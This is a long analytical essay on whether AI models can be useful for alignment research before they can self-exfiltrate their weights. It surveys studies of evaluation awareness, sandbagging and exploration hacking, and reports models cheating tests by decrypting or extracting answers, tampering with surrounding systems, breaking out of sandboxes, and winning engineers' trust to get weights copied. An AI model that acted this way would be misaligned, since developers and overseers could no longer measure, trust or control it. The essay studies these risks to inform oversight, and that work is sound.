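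The researchers who built the AI worm ran it only on a simulated network with strict outside controls, gave it no means of hiding, and withheld the details of its harness. They also informed the Canadian government before publishing. Palisade, by contrast, published its code, instructions and records in full. This lets other researchers check its results, but it also gives anyone with the right chips a working experiment to adapt. Publishing everything is easier to justify here than it would be for a test of a company's real defenses, because Palisade's targets were artificial and the Qwen models that succeeded were already public. A company that found a way to take its own weights would have to keep the details secret, at least until it had fixed the weakness.

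Running tests without internet access makes them safer but less informative about the later steps of an escape. Testers can still see whether an agent reaches a decoy file on a guarded server. To see whether it could rent and pay for a computer, they have to build an imitation cloud company, which may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

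## What a low test score shows

Leike's proposal would clear a model for alignment research if it scores low on both forms of self-exfiltration. As *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out, people who decide whether to release a model and how closely to oversee it treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. But a model can also score low because testers failed to bring out its full ability, or because it held back. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show everything it can do.

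### Too little help and too few attempts

Testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools. The small model behind the AI worm would probably have scored much lower without the harness the researchers built for it, and that score would have underestimated what someone else could do with the model.

Refusals can also look like failures, as GPT-5.4's would have in Palisade's tests. If a company counted refusals as failures and cleared a model because of its low success rate, it would be relying on the model's willingness to refuse, which can change with the wording of the instructions.

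The score also depends on the number of attempts. If a model passes an escape test in 2% of independent attempts, testers who run it 20 times have a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no successes and reporting a rate of zero. If they instead report the chance of at least one success, the same model scores about 18% for ten attempts and about 87% for a hundred. As with RepliBench's scores, the right figure depends on how many tries an agent would get before somebody noticed.

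### Whether models notice a test

Good tools and plenty of attempts don't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, then showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from an evaluation.

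The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A result of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' families. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is testing them.

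Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognize when asked, not how often they make the distinction unprompted. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Others have looked for the distinction inside models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports finding it in all six models it covers.

Recognizing a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are in a test has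 little effect on how reasoning models behave.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

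A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. When one line was added identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the result very tentative.

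Anthropic examines its models' internals during simulated conversations and estimates how often awareness of a test seems to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

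Testers have already had trouble interpreting such results. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. Newer models behaved better in simulations of Mythos 5's attack on a GitHub project, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

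Most of these findings concern how well models behave rather than what they can do, but they are still a problem for tests of self-exfiltration. Instructions to copy a set of weights to another computer make the purpose of the test obvious, and in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment it was knowing the purpose that changed the results.

### Holding back on purpose

A model that deliberately scores below its ability is sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's trends report by the law firm CMS, says that models could sometimes sandbag when testers asked them to, but that AISI had not yet seen one try it spontaneously.

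A model can fail a test on purpose without a hostile motive. For example, it may give a wrong answer to a question about dangerous viruses because it thinks nobody should have the right one. A well-meaning model could fail an escape test for similar reasons, and the company would then underestimate what the model could do for a thief who persuaded it to cooperate.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people can catch a model that sandbags. One team at AISI prepared five versions of the public model Llama 3.3. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests and gave the honest ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

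In the first round, the investigators spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different instructions and examining the models' internals. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. In the second round they had 80 hours and could also train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

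Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training them on tasks where they had not been holding back.

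Ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the models they trained to sandbag may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that sandbags to serve its own goals.

### Models trained to resist learning a skill

A developer that distrusts a low score can train the model on the task with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more common. If the skill still doesn't appear, the developer has stronger evidence that the model lacks it. But training can only reinforce what the model tries, so if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. When a model changes what it tries in order to influence what it learns, researchers call it exploration hacking.

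In April 2026, Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can do this. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small public model, to suppress either its knowledge of biology relevant to weapons or its skill at the programming that AI research requires. Some versions suppressed the ability all the time, others only when they saw a sign of a safety test. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to try to restore it.

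On one set of programming problems, the original model passed about 65% of the checks on its code. A version trained to hold back passed about 20% when the sign was present and performed normally when it was absent. Reinforcement learning barely changed the low score. In the biology test, a similar version got worse at the questions it was holding back on and better at the rest. Models that were only told to do badly did not resist training in this way. On another programming benchmark, one such model regained its original performance within 100 training steps, while a model trained to resist stayed well below that level for more than 500.

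The resisting models were fairly easy to detect. A second AI model could reliably distinguish them from models that were really less capable, even from their final answers alone. Small random changes to the weights also revealed them by temporarily raising the suppressed score while lowering the ordinary one.

Training on examples of correct work restored the skill, because this kind of training doesn't depend on what the model tries. In the biology test, accuracy on the suppressed questions rose from 80% to 98% after ten steps. Restoring the programming skill took about 100 steps. The programming examples came from a smaller model than the one being tested, which suggests that testers don't always need a better model to supply the examples.

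Jang and colleagues also looked for this behavior in leading commercial models that they had not trained to show it. Models that knew only that they were in reinforcement learning rarely reasoned about avoiding an update to their weights, though some knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing dangerous information. In another version, 12 models could find files describing their supposed training. A judging model classified 23.3% of the runs as exploration hacking when the files were most detailed and 17.9% when they were least detailed. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it, and the experiment didn't test whether any could have kept up the behavior through real training.

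The detection results may be too optimistic for stronger models, because the models in the study were small and reasoned openly about doing badly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### What testers can do

The best-supported response is to train the model to do its best on the test itself. Taylor and colleagues' false alarms matter less here than in the game, because a company deciding whether to clear a research model can use the higher score whether the model was hiding a skill or learned it from the demonstration.

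Training a model on the escape test conflicts with Leike's rule against teaching a model to self-exfiltrate. Training on harmless hacking tasks would avoid the conflict, but in Taylor and colleagues' game only training on the suppressed task worked. One compromise is to give a few demonstrations of the escape test to a separate, isolated copy of the model and delete that copy afterward, so the copy that does research never sees them. Someone would still have to produce a correct demonstration, which could be hard if nobody has ever got past the company's defenses.

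Jang and colleagues found that models had more difficulty resisting training on problems with many separate checks than on multiple-choice questions. An escape test that scores each milestone, as Palisade's did, may therefore be harder to sandbag than one that records only success or failure.

A company can also allow for errors by setting its limit well below the danger point. Suppose it thinks a model is too dangerous for research once it succeeds in moving a decoy weight file out in 12% of attempts. If better elicitation might triple the measured rate, and the rate might double before the next test, the company should set its limit at 2%. To be 95% confident that a model is below that limit, it would need about 150 attempts without a success.

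The company should also announce the limit in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that it was unclear what score would have changed it.

Testing only before a public release is too late for a research model, which may have been working inside the company for months by then. Its abilities can also change without a release, through further training or a better harness. Claude models improved so quickly on Palisade's replication test that a company testing once a year could have missed almost all of the improvement.

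OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes removing users' identities from past conversations and seeing how a new model would respond. This should work well for common problems but is less useful for self-exfiltration, because customers seldom ask a model to steal its own weights. Outside testers also usually can't check the results because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private.

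### Test models that misbehave on purpose

If a company searches its model for hidden misalignment and finds nothing, the model may be fine or the search may be too weak. Leike argued in 2023 that developers should test their searches by deliberately training some misaligned models. If a search misses a problem that the developer planted, nobody should trust it to find one that arose by accident.

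He told Wiblin that developers have several advantages in this search because they can look inside a model, change its internals, erase its memory and compare its answers across situations. Developers can measure how much these advantages help by using a model with a known flaw.

Leike also warned that developers who do this could create what they fear, so he would give such models only harmless secret goals. Sandbagging raises the same problem. To check whether an escape test catches a model that hides its skill at escaping, testers would first need a model with that skill.

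Researchers have mostly avoided this by having models hide less dangerous abilities. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, for example, uses models that hide their skill at school mathematics. These models are much safer to build, but nobody knows how far the results carry over to an agent hiding its ability to break into a server. Planted sandbagging may also differ from sandbagging that a model plans itself. Taylor and colleagues note that the self-planned kind could be easier to catch, because the model might reason about its plan in writing, or harder, because the model could adapt when testers try to draw out its skill.

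A company can still learn from these studies how often its methods fail, which it can't learn by testing its research model alone. The results so far don't justify clearing a model based on transcripts and instructions, but they give some support for trusting a low score that stays low after the model is trained on examples of the same task.

### High scores and low scores

A high score proves that a model has an ability if the model really did the task, but models sometimes cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on finding obscure information online, it in some cases recognized the test and decrypted the answers. AISI describes a model that was given a hacking test that was accidentally impossible, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. Testers can rule out cheating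 by reading the record of a successful run. In a hacking test, cheating may itself demonstrate the skill being tested.

A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that the testers gave it good tools and enough attempts, dealt with refusals, and trained it on the task. If a company did all this, the score is fairly good evidence about a model of modest ability. It is weaker evidence about the company's most capable model, which is likely to be better at recognizing tests and may have no stronger model to provide demonstrations.

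Testers may also run out of tasks hard enough to show where a top model's abilities end. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results, and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

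## Whether a model can be good at research and poor at escape

Leike's proposal works only if models become useful for alignment research before they can exfiltrate their own weights. If they learn to escape first, no company will ever have a model that is both useful for this research and unable to escape.

### Four invented models

Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and scores each one from 0 to 100 on research and on escape. It considers a model useful for research if its research score is at least 50, and too dangerous to use if its escape score is at least 20.

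| Model | Released | Research score | Escape score | Can the company use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 30 | 2 | No, it is too weak at research |
| B | Month 6 | 55 | 8 | Yes |
| C | Month 12 | 75 | 16 | Yes |
| D | Month 18 | 90 | 45 | No, it might escape |

The usable period starts in month 6 with B and lasts 12 months, until D becomes the newest model. If the company sets its escape limit at 10, only B passes and the period shrinks to six months. If useful research requires a score of 80, there is no usable period, because D is the only model good enough and it might escape.

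The usable period exists even though both scores rise with every new model, so a study showing that research skill and hacking skill rise together doesn't refute Leike. It matters more which score reaches its threshold first and how much later the other follows.

The company could keep using C for years after month 18, since C does not get worse. The period ends only because the company wants the better research that D can do. A better harness could end it sooner by raising C's escape score. The company could also extend the period by improving its security. If getting past its defenses took an escape score of 50, the company could use D as well.

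A real company would need two escape scores, one for hacking and one for persuasion, and a model would have to stay below a set limit on each.

### Why Leike expected a usable period

When Filan asked whether a good alignment researcher would be dangerous by nature, Leike said it was very hard to know which skills models would gain first as they got larger. He was excited about research on predicting a model's abilities before training. With the question open, he put more hope in how he would build and use the model.

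He wanted to give it small, well-defined tasks and train it on feedback about each step. OpenAI had recently trained a model this way to solve math problems. People judged every step of a solution, which worked better than judging only the final answer because the model learned where it had gone wrong.

Feedback on individual steps may also affect which skills a model learns. Training on final results rewards any method that works, including ones the developer would forbid. OpenAI traced part of its agents' attack on Hugging Face to training that had rewarded them for tampering with the systems around them. A person judging each step would probably have given the tampering a low score.

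Leike admitted it was "very unclear" whether step-by-step training could keep up with training on results in the long run. He was willing to accept a weaker model because he thought an automated researcher has no customers to lose. The aim was a very useful system that the company could trust, even if a more capable one was possible.

That argument has weakened since 2023. Leike imagined a model built for internal use, but Anthropic's alignment experiments have used models from its commercial line. A company that wanted a weaker research model would have to train a separate one or keep using an old one. Companies now compete on how much AI speeds up their research. When METR studied this speedup at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic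 said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that worries about helping its competitors will be reluctant to give its researchers a slower assistant.

There is better evidence that a weaker model can still be useful. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's scores on alignment tests and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's normal alignment training, closed 72%.

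Sonnet 5 worked on failures that people had already identified and knew how to measure, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive heavy training on other tasks. But the result suggests that a company could sometimes use a weaker model to align its strongest one, for example by using C to work on D.

This arrangement creates its own risk, because an agent that trains a stronger model needs some way to start training runs on that model, which may bring the agent closer to the model's weights. C may be too weak to be much of a threat if it escapes, but the company would still have to stop it from sending out D's weights.

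### Why others think there is none

Filan described a critique based on the abilities an automated alignment researcher needs. The system has to be smart and creative enough to think of things people have missed, able to plan toward a goal through steps that aren't obvious, and very good at thinking about misalignment. Someone might reasonably call that combination dangerous in itself. Filan added that if a company could align such a system, it was unclear what problems would be left for it to solve.

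Leike answered the parts separately. He thought language models were already more creative than most people, because they can draw on everything people have written, and in 2023 that had not made them dangerous. He didn't think the model needed long-term goals, because it could do its tasks one at a time. He also thought that aligning a roughly human-level system would leave plenty to solve, because aligning one much smarter than people is harder.

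He said less about the model's understanding of misalignment, which is the hardest part of the critique to answer. A researcher who designs a test for hidden sabotage has to imagine how a saboteur would beat it. But that understanding is more useful for avoiding detection than for breaking into a server, so a model could have it and still be unable to reach its weights.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody has found a task that an AI weak enough to be safe could do and that would stop others from building a deadly AI soon afterward. He believes no such task exists. He also doesn't think people could get around this by having a powerful AI write a plan for them to check, because they couldn't check any plan powerful enough to help.

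Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss OpenAI's plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow that fairly weak AI might help people understand what goes on inside models, but they don't think this would be enough. They argue that the best human researchers have not solved alignment, so an AI at their level would not solve it, and would say so if it was honest. In their view, OpenAI would need an AI smarter than those researchers, but could not trust such an AI until somebody had solved alignment.

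In terms of the table, MIRI sets the research score that counts as useful at something like 95, and a model that good would have passed the escape limit long before. Leike set the useful score much lower. He told Wiblin that he was aiming for a system about as smart as the smartest alignment researchers, not one vastly smarter. He expected progress to come from quantity, with automated researchers doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. That much work might solve a problem that a few hundred people have failed to solve in two decades.

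Having many answers helps most when someone can tell the good ones from the bad. Leike believes evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. Yudkowsky denies this for the work that matters most, and people's poor record at spotting sabotaged research gives his view some support. A usable period of a year could produce a great deal if Leike is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, even a longer one would mostly add answers that nobody could check.

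MIRI's argument is much stronger against the claim that a safe model could solve the whole alignment problem than against the claim that it could do useful work. Anthropic's experiments have shown that models can do some useful alignment research, but not that this research will be enough to make the next generation of models safe.

### How much research models now do

The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that outperformed people on one alignment problem in spring 2026 still benefited from human direction. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different research direction in one setup and let the agents choose their own in another. The agents that chose their own soon settled on the same few directions, such as having a model learn from its own answers, and made slower progress.

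In its later study, Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, it closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors Claude because it could test and revise a method more than 150 times in a single run, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Claude also relied heavily on known ideas. For flattery, 98% of its proposals used the same published technique.

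Choosing what to study remains harder for models than carrying out a study. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Claude's judgment about which research goals to pursue still has large gaps.

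Claude is getting better at smaller research decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 covers far more than alignment. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most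 of the work from general instructions while people supervise.

By this measure, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August but did none of it with full autonomy. Claude led only about 1% of the work in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, so nearly all of the rise in that share came in about five months. The Claude models that rated the work may have overstated Claude's role.

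A task that Claude finishes in an hour may wait two days for a person to review it, so research doesn't get a quarter faster when Claude leads a quarter of the work. METR spent 11 weeks looking for the effect on speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

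Earlier estimates were rougher still. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's February risk report, found that models had already mastered most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic judged their research ability mainly by surveying 16 employees. METR warned that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Its low-confidence guess is that AI sped up their work by a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

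Models were clearly useful for some alignment research by April 2026 and for a wide range of AI research by August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

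According to KSL, safety work took up about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power it used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. The higher share for research carried out by AI fits Leike's prediction to Filan that automation would help alignment more than it helped the rest of the field, because far fewer people work on alignment.

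### Whether hacking skill comes with research skill

Many hacking skills are ordinary programming skills. To fix a bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it goes wrong, and runs tests until the guess holds up. A hacker looking for a security flaw does much the same, then uses the flaw instead of repairing it. A good research engineer must also be able to move big files and make unfamiliar software work, and a model that runs experiments on a large computing cluster practices both constantly. Improvement at these steps accounted for most of the recent progress in Palisade's replication tests.

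In April 2026, Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack. It said the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that the improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. However, the model's training text very likely included a great deal about computer security, so we can't tell from this statement how well the model would hack if Anthropic had removed that material.

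The same announcement contains the best evidence that a model can have one kind of skill for a while without the other. Anthropic had asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The nine copies that did so well at alignment research were also Opus 4.6. At least for this kind of hacking, it was a real example of model B, with useful research skill and very little ability to write new attacks.

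This usable period was short, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company could have kept using Opus 4.6 for research later, but Claude's share of its research grew mainly between March and August, when models much better at hacking were available.

Opus 4.6 also looks far less safe in Palisade's experiments, where it usually took over a poorly defended computer and got a copied model working on it. It could exploit easy, common flaws but could rarely write an attack on well-tested software. Whether it was below the limit for a research model therefore depended on which kind of flaw it would have to exploit to reach its weights, and Anthropic has not published a test of that.

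Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of public models and found that a single underlying factor accounted for most of the differences in their scores on standard tests. Much of that pattern arises because larger models, trained with more computing power, do better at nearly everything. The pattern is good evidence about what happens if developers simply build bigger models, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer could deliberately hold back one skill.

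AISI tests models separately on simplified AI research tasks and simplified self-replication tasks. It therefore has the data to measure how closely the two skills rise together, but its trends report doesn't give a correlation. A chart of both scores for each model would be more useful, because it would show which skill came first.

Research can also give a model practice at getting around restrictions. When Anthropic searched about 1,600 records from its study of ten alignment failures, it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. It had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting the test answers from the remote server that scored its work. Like stealing weights, this involves getting protected data out of a computer that the agent is only supposed to query, although the two acts are otherwise very different. If training rewards successful research without catching such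 cheating, the model may get better at extracting protected data as it gets better at research.

Of the skills a model needs to escape, hiding may be the weakest. METR's tester found Claude models bad at key parts of running agents secretly inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents set off alarms before they attacked Hugging Face. A company that investigates every alarm might therefore still be able to use a model that hacks well. But by October, OpenAI's strongest models were breaking out of hardened sandboxes when the company asked them to try.

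For models trained in the usual way, the evidence favors Filan's critique on hacking. The usable period lasted months rather than years, and by any strict standard it had ended before the companies did most of their automated research. It may not have ended under a looser standard, which only requires that a model be unable to reach guarded weights without anyone noticing. No company has published the measurement that would settle this. The question is hard to settle partly because research ability is becoming harder to measure as it improves, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

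### Whether persuasion follows general ability

Persuasion seems to depend less on general ability than hacking does. In the British study of political conversations with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive on their 100-point scale. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released at different times differed by more than that. Training a model with only 8 billion weights to persuade made it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o.

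A company could therefore make a model much better at research without making it much more persuasive, as long as the company avoided training it to persuade. The company would also have to watch for accidental gains in persuasiveness, since a training change unrelated to politics might have caused the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Ordinary training is one way this could happen. Leike told Wiblin that when people reward answers they believe are true, some of those answers are false, so the training partly rewards the model for telling people what they already believe. For a research model, alignment researchers would give the rewards. A model that spent months learning which proposals win their approval would learn something about alignment, but also about how to convince them.

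This puts Leike's two safeguards in tension. Training on final results can teach a model to get around technical barriers, as it did at OpenAI. Training on people's approval of each step avoids some of that, but it gives the model more practice at persuading people. A company could reduce this problem by having reviewers check each step against experiments instead of relying on how good it sounds, though this is easy only for things like a line of code and is hard for a suggestion about what to study next.

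A useful model may also gain influence without becoming better at persuasion. If its advice has been right 95 times out of 100, an engineer will reasonably start checking it less. The engineer might then approve the model's request to move some files, when the same request would have looked suspicious from a less reliable assistant. A model that is very good at research will eventually earn this kind of trust, so a low score on a persuasion test with strangers would not show that it has little influence over the people it works with.

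The usable period for persuasion is therefore probably longer than the one for hacking, and may not have ended, though nobody has tested this on engineers who have access to the weights. Companies can do more to prevent this form of escape without weakening the model, because they can limit what a single engineer can do. If two people must independently check and approve any copying of the weights, a model that one of them trusts completely still has to persuade the other.

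## Limiting these abilities during training

A developer can make a model do badly on an escape test by training it to refuse, blocking its output, or leaving it without the skill to escape. Only the last meets Leike's condition, which is about what a research model can do. Developers have four main ways to keep a skill out of a model during training: filtering the training text, choosing what to reward, unlearning, and confining the skill to a removable part of the model. The best published results are for limiting knowledge of dangerous viruses, which is easier to isolate than hacking or persuasion.

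### Refusing, blocking and lacking the skill

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals and rewarding it for declining similar requests. The model learns a new response, but the skill stays in its weights. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, calls this suppression and reserves "removal" for cases where nobody can recover the capability. People often get past refusals by disguising a harmful request as a teaching exercise. Refusal training also gives little protection against a model that decides on its own to exfiltrate its weights, because there is no request for it to refuse.

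Blocking relies on separate programs that monitor a model's work and stop it when they detect something forbidden. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without these programs on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. The model reproduced 78.8% of the flaws with the blocks off and 1.0% with them on. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 73.1% and 7.1%. Because the blocking programs run on Anthropic's servers and leave the model's weights unchanged, a copy of Opus 4.8 on someone else's server would hack at the higher rate. Blocks can still help prevent an escape, as long as the company leaves them on when its own staff use the model.

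### Filtering the training text

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. To filter the data, a developer removes chosen documents before that stage begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this search and stayed in. The researchers either dropped the rest or sent them to a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples to tell worrying biology from harmless biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

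They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. When questions didn't list possible answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models given the best available protection after pretraining. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and a thief could use more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model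 Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. This is a serious limitation of filtering for a research agent, which spends much of its time looking things up. A company could also filter what the agent can read, for example by leaving hacking manuals out of a stored collection of web pages like the one OpenAI's agents now browse.

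Filters also miss some documents. If a million documents in the training data teach something about breaking into computers, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 10,000 behind. Siddiqui and colleagues say that filtering depends on finding nearly all the relevant text. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. They also cite a test that found filtering had not worked for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights.

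A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until training ends, and then has to start again. Even one run at the size O'Brien and colleagues used is expensive. A later study that built on their work used around 20,000 chip-hours for a run of that size. A company is unlikely to repeat a full-scale run just to get a safer research assistant.

### Leaving out a company's own documents

A company could also filter text about itself out of the training data. To get its weights out, a model must have or find information about where the company stores them, how it monitors the network, and who has access. Internal documents describe all of this, and a company that trains a model on its own code and messages to make it more useful to staff may include this information by accident. Staff directories, private conversations and records of past security incidents have very little value for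 alignment research, so the company could leave them out with almost no loss.

Public text is harder to deal with because employees give talks, publish papers and describe their jobs online, and a model might infer a good deal from this text. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which models pieced together general knowledge from separate hints in their training data. A company could remove pages that name its staff, but it would probably miss many of them.

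The open-book result matters here too, because an agent that can search the company's files while it works doesn't need to have learned them in training. Filtering therefore only makes sense if the company also limits which files the agent can open. Keeping such material in files lets the company record who reads it and withdraw access, whereas the company can't easily remove what the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for customers, in which a developer keeps sensitive knowledge out of the weights and lets only trusted users connect the model to a database that holds it.

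Published work on AI oversight is a harder case. A paper on how monitors fail could help a model evade one, but an alignment researcher needs to know what it says. One compromise is to leave the most sensitive details out of training and supply them only for tasks that require them. An agent cleaning up a dataset, for example, doesn't need to know how the company detects large data transfers.

### Choosing what to reward

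After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks. The tasks and the rule for success that they choose both affect which skills the model practices. The simplest precaution is to leave out hacking tasks. This doesn't require retraining the model from the beginning, and its other skills lose only what hacking practice would have taught it about computers.

Leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training may do little to limit a model's hacking ability. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it did not deliberately train the model on such tasks. Opus 5 nevertheless turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 131 of 250 attempts, about six times as often as Opus 4.8. When AISI tested an early version on a simulated company network, the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a result similar to that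 of Claude Mythos 5.

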